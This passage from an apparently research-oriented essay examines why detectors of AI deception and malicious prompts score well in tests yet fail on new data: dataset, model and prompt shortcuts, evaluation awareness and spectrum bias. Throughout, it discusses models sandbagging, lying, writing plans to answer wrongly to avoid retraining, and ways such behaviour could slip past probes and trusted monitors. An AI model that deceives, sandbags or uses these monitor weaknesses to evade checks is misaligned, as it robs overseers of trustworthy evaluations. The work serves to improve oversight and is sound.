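The fake reviews in the 2011 dataset came from a different website than the truthful ones. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, separated the effect of lying from the effect of origin. They recruited smartphone owners through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and had them write both truthful and fake reviews of phones they owned. A classifier could tell these apart with an accuracy of 60% for positive reviews and 70% for negative ones. When the researchers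 replaced the truthful Prolific reviews with Amazon reviews of similar phones, the accuracy rose to 87% and 84%. But a classifier did almost as well at distinguishing truthful Prolific reviews from Amazon ones, even though both sets were supposed to be truthful. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, despite coming from verified buyers, which would blur this comparison. Still, the text of the reviews seems to have differed strongly by origin and only modestly by truthfulness.

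Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove all differences of origin. They asked German and English speakers to argue for claims such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", and labelled an argument deceptive if its writer did not believe the claim. The deceptive and honest texts therefore came from the same task and the same kind of participant. Several classifiers and language models that had done well on older datasets performed close to chance on these texts. The researchers also found that, of the verbal cues earlier work had linked to lying, different ones predicted deception in different datasets. They conclude that earlier successes came largely from how the data was collected.

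That may well be right, but the low stakes of the task could also explain their results. Writers have little to lose by arguing for a claim about watermelon seeds, whether or not they believe it, and Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the signs of deception. Removing the shortcuts may also have removed some of the signal. A failure to detect lies from text also doesn't imply that a probe would fail, since a model's activations could contain information that its text doesn't.

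### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this problem affects probes that detect malicious prompts. These prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other material that an agent reads). Most deception probes use the same technique, a logistic regression on a language model's activations, so the problem could affect them too.

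The data came from 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. For most of the tests, Fomin merged a dataset of 114 prompts into a much larger one of the same kind, leaving 17. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and six are mixed. One of the benign datasets is 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and one of the malicious ones is about 10,000 attempts to extract a password. A probe could label an Enron email correctly just by identifying which dataset it came from.

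Fomin first tested the probe by ordinary cross-validation and then by leave-one-dataset-out testing. In the second method, the researcher trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this until each dataset has had its turn. The AUROC fell for all four models:

| Model whose activations the probe reads | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
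|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, this means the probe put about one in 250 pairs of malicious and benign prompts in the wrong order when it had seen examples from every dataset, and about one in 11 when it hadn't. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, and the AUROC on these was 0.997, so they were no better than a random split at revealing this increase in errors.

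The overall figures average over large differences between datasets. On Enron emails, the probe was 99.2% accurate when its training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% accurate when it did not. All of these emails are benign, so the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that relied on the first figure could get more than twenty times as many false alarms as it expected. On another dataset, SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The results also varied unpredictably between models. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, out of the training data, the probe on Llama still detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

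The leave-one-dataset-out AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and these scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Part of the fall in AUROC could therefore come from shifted scores, even where a probe still ranked the prompts within a dataset fairly well. Shifted scores would still be a problem in practice, because whoever uses the probe has to choose a threshold before seeing the new data.

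### Which features depend on a single dataset?

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the model's activations, and 96.6% of the time using the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features. Here there were 131,072 features, of which only about 47 were active at any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

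The 96.6% result shows that a probe could use the identity of the dataset, but not that it does. Business emails and requests for help with code have different subjects, so a language model's activations should differ between them even if the probe that reads those activations responds only to attacks.

To find out which features the probe's success depended on, Fomin compared the weight of each feature before and after removing a dataset from the training data:

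r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in the probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight in the probe trained without dataset i. The measure r_j, called coefficient retention, is the smallest of these ratios. Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full probe, 3.6 without the Enron emails, and 0.12 without one collection of jailbreaks. The ratios are then 0.90 and 0.03. If no other ratio is lower, the retention is 0.03, and nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from the jailbreak collection. A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps nearly all of its weight whichever dataset is left out.

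Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These shares depend on the chosen cut-off, and Llama's would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Of Llama's 14 shortcut features, eight were about as common in benign prompts as in malicious ones. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so a researcher who checked only for that difference would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

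But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to attacks. The benchmark has only one large collection of attempts to extract a password. A feature that responded to such attempts would be a good sign of an attack, but it could still lose its weight once that collection was removed, because nothing else in the training data would support it. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features depended on this collection. Some may reflect the system prompt that all its examples share, while others may reflect the attack itself.

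Removing all the shortcut features also barely changed the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Repairs that did not work

Machine-learning researchers have several standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma:

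| Repair | Change on held-out datasets, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises the classifier for using information that reveals the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving examples from small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
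| Giving the categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes near closing a gap of 8 points or more. The small gain from adversarial training was also unreliable, since Fomin found no settings that both improved accuracy and gave stable results across runs. The search was not exhaustive, so a more careful one might do better.

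The second repair is the most informative because it made things worse. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. With the repair, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The fall is understandable because InjecAgent is the only dataset in the benchmark whose attacks arrive in the output of a tool. Knowing that an example comes from InjecAgent is therefore almost the same as knowing that it contains such an attack, and a method that deletes one piece of information will tend to delete the other. This is a milder form of the problem that Janizek described for COVID-19. More varied data would probably help more than a cleverer way of training on the same data.

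### Are single-class datasets to blame?

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so the accuracy gap might simply result from combining them and disappear in a better benchmark. To address this, Fomin looks only at the six mixed datasets. The gap averaged 12.5 points on five of them, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. This average excludes the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95.3% malicious and so nearly single-class. Including BIPIA would have raised the average to 41.1 points, so leaving it out is the more cautious choice.

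In one of the mixed datasets, known as jayavibhav after the person who posted it, 49.7% of the prompts are malicious, so knowing that a prompt comes from this dataset is almost no help in predicting its label. The probe's accuracy was 94.5% on the dataset's own test set but 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. The probe can't have lost those 25 points merely because it could no longer tell which dataset a prompt came from.

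The detector must have learned something from within the dataset that it did not learn from the others. This could be a finer shortcut, such as a template that the dataset's makers used only for the malicious half, much as the two departments at Mount Sinai used different scanners. It could also be a type of attack that the other datasets lack, or a different idea of what counts as malicious.

The objection still has some merit. Most of Llama's shortcut features depended on single-class datasets, and one of the five remaining mixed datasets is 90.5% malicious. Fomin also does not say whether the probes in this comparison were trained without the single-class datasets or only scored without them. If those datasets stayed in the training data, the probes could have learned patterns from them that lowered their scores on the mixed datasets. The 12.5 points are good evidence that a gap remains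 when single-class datasets are excluded from scoring, but they don't show how large the gap would be if those datasets were excluded from training too.

### What a held-out dataset cannot show

A detector may do badly on a new dataset because shortcuts it learned from the training datasets no longer work, or because the new examples are harder, of a different kind or labelled by a different rule. The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing combines all these effects. For example, Fomin's benchmark has two datasets of plainly harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on the pair was 71.1% when only one was left out of training at a time, and 44.6% when both were left out. The probe may have relied on wording that the two datasets happen to share, or it may have needed to see some harmful requests to recognise others.

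DeGrave and colleagues tested whether their networks did worse on the Valencia images because those images were harder to classify. Their positive training images came mostly from scientific publications, which tend to show visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the patients may have had normal-looking lungs. They relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap in performance remained. A similar check for malicious prompts or deception would need a held-out dataset with the same kinds of example and the same definition as the training data. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a detector fails on new data because it learned a shortcut or because the kinds of deception really differ.

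The gap is sometimes small. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained text classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and tested them on nine others. On the new datasets, the AUROC of the best classifier, which was based on a small language model called DeBERTa, fell only from 0.996 to 0.976, and its sensitivity fell from 96% to 91%. This is a much better result than Fomin's, but the published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. The two studies used different datasets and kinds of classifier, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast. The nine new datasets also contained only 376 malicious prompts in total.

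The comparison also included a very simple classifier that looks at the words in a prompt and ignores their order. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.951, so vocabulary alone still ranked most of the new prompts correctly, but its sensitivity dropped from 62% to 40%. The words that attacks share may be part of what makes them attacks. But people who collect jailbreaks may also favour certain styles, in which case a detector could use those styles as a shortcut across many collections.

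A detector can therefore pass a leave-one-dataset-out test while relying on a shortcut, if the held-out dataset contains the same shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at many hospitals, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals too, which would help them predict who had COVID-19 wherever infection rates differed between men and women. Many deception datasets likewise get their lies by telling a model to lie, so a detector could still learn to recognise the instruction if any one of those datasets were left out.

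## Can a detector recognise the model or the prompt instead of the deception?

Even within one dataset, the way researchers produce an example can leave traces that predict its label. They usually get deceptive text by prompting or training a model to deceive. If one model wrote the deceptive texts and another wrote the honest ones, a classifier can score well by telling the two models apart. If the same model wrote both under different prompts, the classifier can learn to recognise the prompt.

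### Which model wrote the text?

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) tried to detect sandbagging from a model's text alone. They trained classifiers on embeddings of deceptive and honest texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a whole text, and texts with similar content or style get similar lists. When the deceptive texts came from a different model than the honest ones, the classifiers detected 89% of the deceptive texts (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When both kinds came from the same model, they detected 2% (0% to 8%).

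A detector with no useful information could easily produce that 2%, because it would flag deceptive and honest texts equally often. At a threshold that flags 2% of honest texts, it would also catch about 2% of deceptive ones.

Lin and colleagues also ran a negative control, a comparison in which a sound detector should find no difference. Suppose a detector flags 89 of 100 deceptive texts by model A and 3 of 100 honest texts by model B. You can't tell from these figures whether it responds to deception or to model A, because all the deceptive texts are by model A and all the honest ones are by model B. The control adds 100 honest texts by model A. The detector should flag about 3 of them if it responds to deception, and about 89 if it responds to model A. Lin and colleagues found that their method told the honest texts of different models apart with high accuracy, and they conclude that it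 had learned model identity instead of deception.

The fall from 89% to 2% shows that this detector depended on the differences between models. The control alone, like Fomin's classifier for identifying datasets, shows only that a detector could use them.

This result is about text embeddings, but a probe applied to transcripts written by several models could have the same weakness. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore mixed transcripts of different origin within each group of examples.

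### Wrong answers and deliberate errors

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust, usually a weaker one, rates how suspicious an untrusted model's outputs are. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so correctness alone accounts for about 44% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

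A sandbagging model gives wrong answers, so a monitor that flags only wrong answers will seem to work if the honest model in the test is usually right. Suppose the sandbagger gets 60% of its answers wrong and the honest model 10%. If the monitor flags every wrong answer, its AUROC would be 0.75. If the honest model were weak and also got 60% wrong, the AUROC would be 0.50. The second comparison matters more in practice, because developers who see a low score want to know whether the model can't do the task or is holding back. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers control for correctness, use deceptive and honest texts from the same model, and always include an honest-against-honest comparison.

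A monitor's own knowledge can also help it predict the label. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026 asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. The group kept 60 questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then attached the same reply to all 120, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three monitors still distinguished the false replies from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking only whether a monitor could answer the question itself gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where the monitor's knowledge was the same, the remaining difference between its scores for true and false replies was indistinguishable from chance.

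A monitor can reasonably doubt a model that denies knowing something most models know, but this inference only works if the monitor and the tested model know much the same things. It should work worst when the model hides knowledge that the monitor lacks, which is likely when a weak monitor checks a much stronger model for dangerous abilities.

### Comparing a model with itself

As an alternative, Lin and colleagues propose cross-context consistency, which detected 67% of sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%. They describe the method more fully in *Same Question, Different Lies*. A model that lacks an ability should fail in much the same way however one words the question. A model that only pretends has to choose each time how to appear weak, and those choices may not agree. The researchers therefore ask the same question in several wordings, compute an embedding of each answer, and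 measure how far apart the embeddings are:

distance between answers u and v = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The method averages these distances, and a high average is a sign of sandbagging.

The method needs no labelled examples for training, so it can't learn which model or dataset the deceptive ones came from. But someone still has to choose a threshold, and an honest model whose answers vary a lot could exceed one chosen for a more predictable model. A model could also sandbag consistently, for example by always giving the answer it rates second best. At the reported rates, if one in ten of the cases under review involved sandbagging, about 60% of the flags would be correct. Lin and colleagues take their result as proof that there is a signal to detect, but consider the problem still open.

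*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses the same name for a different measure. It compares a model's answers before and after the researchers add context that shouldn't affect them, and treats stable answers as more credible.

### Traces of training

Researchers who use model organisms may not have honest and deceptive answers from the same model, and the training that made a model deceptive can leave traces of its own. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Introspection Adapters*. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own trained behaviour when asked. They trained each adapter on hundreds of versions of a model, mostly Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour. They took precautions against incidental cues, such as rewriting training examples that mentioned the behaviour too openly.

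They then applied an adapter to two sandbagging models from an earlier exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. With the adapter, the two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other hidden behaviours.

The difference is encouraging, but the claims mostly described the wrong behaviour. A typical one was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password. The adapter's training examples included this kind of sandbagging, but the two models sandbagged in a different way. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the two models may resemble those examples in ways unrelated to sandbagging, such as the training method or the style of response. The comparison models had hidden behaviours too, so the adapter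 can't have been responding merely to extra training. It could still have been responding to a more specific trace of that training, and the researchers had no harmless models on the same base to use as a control.

Ordinary models also produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, and three of its answers were false confessions. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave six. A confession of sandbagging is therefore weak evidence unless one knows how often harmless models produce one.

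### Text that reveals the behaviour

The prompt can be even easier to recognise, because it may state the behaviour outright. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In such tests, the system prompt often asks for the behaviour, or the chain of thought discusses it. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

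They also trained model organisms that had the behaviour but never put it into words. On these models, the sandbagging probe's AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

The comparison with model organisms changes two things at once, because these models learned the behaviour through training and not from a prompt. A trained habit of failing may produce different activations from a decision to follow an instruction. Filtering out the tokens where a model plans its deception avoids this problem, but it could remove real signal along with the shortcut, because the activations may represent an intention to deceive most strongly at those tokens.

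Revealing text is a shortcut if it will be absent when someone uses the detector. For example, a probe may rely on the experimenter's instruction to sandbag. It will miss a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, because that model's prompt will contain no such instruction. The probe may also raise a false alarm when a model receives the instruction and ignores it.

A plan in the chain of thought is fairer evidence, since the model wrote it as part of the deception. If a model writes that it will answer wrongly to avoid retraining, a detector should flag the answer. But this only works as long as models write such plans down. Smith and colleagues add that if researchers also take their labels from the chain of thought, every positive example will contain talk of deception. The test then can't show whether a detector recognises deception or only talk of it.

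A monitor that reads the text can also use fair evidence of this sort, so the strongest reason to use a probe is to catch deception that the text doesn't show. Results on model organisms are discouraging, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes catch deception that models never verbalise, including in tests where a reader could not identify the falsehood from the transcript.

### The same prompt for both answers

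One way to find out whether a probe relies on the prompt is to put the honest and the deceptive answer under the same one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* did this with invented characters. The researchers had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first each answer keeps its own system prompt, so the prompt predicts the label perfectly. In the control, both answers follow the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for four earlier probes and for one that the researchers designed themselves:

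| What the probe's training data contained | Separate prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True statements after an honest or a dishonest instruction (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers under identical prompts (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 |
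| Simple true and false answers, some after an instruction to answer falsely (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The DolusChat probe hardly changed, which makes sense because the prompt could never have predicted the label in its training data. The first two probes did much worse, but relying on the prompt can't fully explain their results. A probe that read only the prompt couldn't separate two answers to the same prompt, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.328 means that the probe usually rated the true answer as more deceptive.

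This may be because the control reverses two other patterns. Under the flat-earther's prompt, the true answer is the less likely one and disobeys the instruction to play the character. A probe that has learned to associate obedience with honesty will rank the answers backwards. The researchers tested this with sums. They asked for the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the DolusChat probe scored 0.032. A probe that passes the test for one shortcut may therefore still rely on another. On the newer Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the separate tests for obedience and likelihood almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 when both answers had the same prompt, so it probably relies on some further shortcut.

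Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out when it is possible to tell a detector of lies from a detector of instructions. Suppose half the examples have an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, and the model lies at a rate d_honest under the first and d_deceptive under the second. The label "the instruction was deceptive" then matches the label "the model lied" at this rate:

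agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Jayabahu measured these rates in a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and the deceptive instruction tells the model to give a rival the wrong one. A Gemma model never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, so the agreement was 1. No amount of such data could show which of the two labels a probe had learned. A Llama model lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, for an agreement of 0.785. The labels disagree in the other 21.5% of cases, which could be used to tell which label a probe had learned.

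Jayabahu then ran a negative control with replies that mention no value, so none could be a lie. A probe still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000. On wordings and rounds of the game outside its training data, the AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.95. The probe can't have been detecting lies, though it may have been detecting an intention that the instruction had created.

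This result comes from one toy game, not a replication of Apollo's probe. But Jayabahu quotes a similar caution from Apollo's paper, that the probe depends partly on whether the scenario relates to deception. The result is also consistent with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the choice of training prompts has a large effect on a probe's accuracy.

### Recognising a test

Many of the prompts used to draw out deception are also rather implausible. Smith and colleagues looked at MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models stay honest under pressure. In one of its prompts, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House and has an incident to hide when the president comes to inspect. Gemini 2.5 Pro first described snapping to attention, then assured the president that everything was secure. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, but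 it reads like fiction.

The researchers asked several Google models whether each system prompt was likely to appear in real use, and included prompts that developers had written for real applications as a comparison. All the models except Gemma 3 27B rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts. Because a yes-or-no question might itself suggest that something is wrong, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the prompt writer's job. It very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK, but rarely for the real prompts.

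Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks. There is some evidence that Gemini considers this unprompted, since it added stage directions when no one had asked whether the scenario was real. It also almost always dropped the character when a user told it to stop role-playing.

If a model's activations reflect whether a prompt looks like a test, a deception probe could learn to use that signal. This shortcut would help when the deceptive examples come mainly from staged scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary chat. Suppose the signal is present in 80% of the deceptive examples but only 10% of the honest ones. A detector that responded only to this signal would have an AUROC of 0.85. In real use, it would miss lies in ordinary-looking conversations and flag honest answers to strange requests. The shortcut would not help on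 a dataset where the honest and deceptive answers come from the same scenarios.

The evidence that detectors recognise the model or the prompt instead of the deception is still indirect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model thinks it is being evaluated. Benchmark questions usually have a standard layout, so the study varied layout and context separately and matched the prompts for length. Its results on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that such probes may respond to the layout and not to the context, so it isn't clear that they can recognise a test as such. A deception detector could respond to the same layout, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

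The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points to a more direct test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected transcripts of the institute's everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare with transcripts from evaluations. They wanted to find out how often models mention being tested in each setting, and whether the task or the surrounding environment prompts the remark. The same kind of data would make a good negative control for a deception detector. If the detector gave higher scores to honest work from evaluations than to honest work on the same tasks in real use, it would be responding at least partly to the evaluation setting.

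## What happens when the test examples are the clear-cut ones?

A detector's reported accuracy could be misleading if its test consisted mostly of blatant lies and plain chat, even if the detector avoided every shortcut and responded only to deception. The CEA test's reported accuracy was misleading for a similar reason after its first trial, which was on advanced cancers.

### The same detector on two mixes

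Suppose a detector catches 95% of blatant deception and 40% of subtle deception. Its overall sensitivity is the average of these figures, weighted by how common each kind is. If nine in ten deceptive examples are blatant, this gives

sensitivity = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

If only one in five is blatant, it gives

sensitivity = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

The false positive rate also depends on which honest examples the test includes. Suppose the detector flags 1% of honest plain chat and 20% of honest fiction. A test that uses only plain chat will give a false positive rate of 1%. If 10% of honest traffic is fiction and the rest is plain chat, the rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

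For a million outputs, of which one in 1,000 is deceptive, the two mixes compare as follows:

| | Mix in the test | Mix in use |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive outputs caught, out of 1,000 | 895 | 510 |
| Honest outputs flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 28,971 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.2% | 1.7% |

Reviewers who expected 11 false alarms for every correct flag would get 57. The honest examples contribute more to this increase than the deceptive ones. If only the false positive rate had changed, 3.0% of flags would be correct, compared with 4.9% if only the sensitivity had changed. Fiction makes up a tenth of the honest traffic but causes 69% of the false alarms.

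The overall AUROC is also a weighted average of the AUROCs for each pairing of a kind of deception with a kind of honest example. Suppose that, against plain chat, the AUROC is 0.99 for blatant deception and 0.85 for subtle deception, and that against fiction it is 0.90 for blatant deception and 0.60 for subtle deception. The overall AUROC is then 0.976 in the test and 0.856 in use. Without any fiction, the figure in use would be only slightly better, at 0.878. The AUROC may therefore change very little when researchers add the examples that cause most of the false alarms.

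### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

Epidemiologists call a true difference in a test's accuracy between groups a spectrum effect. It leads to spectrum bias only when a study reports the accuracy for one group or mix as if it applied to another. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that spectrum effects are so common because many conditions are a matter of degree, and a test with some error mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. They give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Most women there are either definitely pregnant or are friends and relatives who probably aren't, so the test would look more accurate than it would in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

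Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, measured such an effect for a urine dipstick test for infection. They enrolled 366 consecutive patients, and doctors estimated each patient's probability of infection from the symptoms before the dipstick test. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients with an estimated probability above 50%, compared with 56% among the other 259. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

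This study avoids bias by reporting both figures. A study would be biased if it enrolled only patients with obvious symptoms but recommended the dipstick for everyone. Its 92% would mislead doctors about patients with less obvious symptoms, for whom they most need a test because they already suspect an infection in the others.

Sensitivity and specificity can also move in opposite directions. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smears from 1,781 women. Some had come for routine screening, and others to a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear. All had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal.

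| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women with precancerous changes or cancer | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |

The positive likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into the one number that someone with a positive result needs:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

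odds after a positive result = odds before × positive likelihood ratio

In the screening group, 70 women had the disease and 1,250 did not, so the odds before the test were 0.056. Multiplying by that group's likelihood ratio of 12.3 gives odds of 0.69, or a 41% chance of disease after an abnormal smear. A doctor who used the referral clinic's ratio would estimate the chance at 12%. For the invented deception detector, the likelihood ratio falls from 89.5 in the test to 17.6 in use.

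Part of the difference between the two groups of women came from the people reading the smears. When pathologists read the same slides without knowing the women's history, specificity at the referral clinic rose from 60% to 77% and sensitivity fell slightly. Knowing about an earlier abnormal smear may have made the original readers quicker to call a slide abnormal. An alarming system prompt might likewise make a monitor flag more examples of every kind, which would raise its sensitivity and lower its specificity.

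Elie and Coste use the term "spectrum bias" only for differences that change the likelihood ratios. In the ordinary reading of the smears, for example, age affected sensitivity and specificity but had no separate effect on the likelihood ratios, so they count it as a spectrum effect without bias. This definition suits a doctor interpreting a result, but it is less suitable for an AI developer, who also needs to know how much deception goes undetected, which depends on sensitivity alone.

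If a study reports accuracy for each group separately, readers can weight the results by how common each group is in their own setting. Developers can sample their honest traffic to estimate how much of it is fiction, but they can't easily estimate what share of deception is subtle, because people tend not to notice subtle deception.

### How deceptive examples become clear-cut

Lies that researchers instruct a model to tell can be much easier to detect than other deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B using Apollo's pair of honest and dishonest prompts, then tested it on ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt openly tells the model to lie, 0.842 on requests for disinformation, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on MASK questions that pressure the model to lie about well-known facts. The mean across the ten datasets was 0.689, so testing only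 on the game would have made the probe look nearly perfect when it was much less accurate on other kinds of deception.

Subtlety can't be the whole explanation, however, because an AUROC of 0.374 is well below chance.

Researchers also drop examples that are hard to classify. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for several types of deception. To serve as an example of one type, a response had to score higher for that type than for any other, and the researchers dropped ties before training and testing their probes. An answer that conceals one fact and invents another could tie and be dropped. In a different experiment on changing the model's behaviour, they scored every response and dropped none.

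Exclusions can remove a large share of the answers. For one dataset, Natarajan and colleagues list 1,136 answers, 878 honest and 22 dishonest, which leaves 236, about a fifth, in neither group. One of these figures may be a misprint, since the two groups in another row add up to more than the stated total, but an exclusion of that size would greatly affect measured accuracy.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are clearly deceptive, 400 are clearly honest and 200 are ambiguous. Half of the ambiguous answers are in fact deceptive. A detector flags 95% of the clear deceptions and 2% of the clearly honest answers, but 50% of the ambiguous deceptions and 30% of the ambiguous honest answers:

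| | Ambiguous answers dropped | All answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 380 of 400 (95%) | 430 of 500 (86%) |
| False positive rate | 8 of 400 (2%) | 38 of 500 (7.6%) |

The false positive rate nearly quadruples. Real researchers would find the right-hand column harder to fill in, because they would first have to decide how to classify the ambiguous answers, and judges may disagree about that. But they can always report how many answers they dropped and how many of those the detector flagged. Kohn and colleagues recommend something similar for medical tests, where unclear results would get their own row in the table.

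Researchers select questions the model knows the answer to, to ensure that its false answers are lies. Cooney and colleagues collected lies about trivia with 64 different prompts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The test of invented characters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had a stricter filter. The researchers sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and discarded questions that it got wrong. A model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would pass a single check half the time, but give five correct answers in a row only 3% of the time.

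They also required all three of their models to contradict the facts clearly when playing the character. To find enough questions, they had Claude Opus 4.8 analyze the failures and propose new questions until there were 100 good ones for a character or ten rounds had brought no improvement. The resulting 8,916 responses therefore come from a search for clear falsehoods on questions that every model could answer correctly.

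These filters make the labels much more trustworthy, but they exclude lies about things a model is only fairly sure of. An agent that reports "the fix should work" when it thinks the chance is 30% has misled its user in a way that trivia questions don't cover. Such cases are probably harder to detect, but we can't measure how much harder from the filtered datasets.

### The choice of honest examples

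Like Apollo's researchers, Natarajan and colleagues calibrated their probes on simple, harmless chat. They compared the probes' scores with the median score on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

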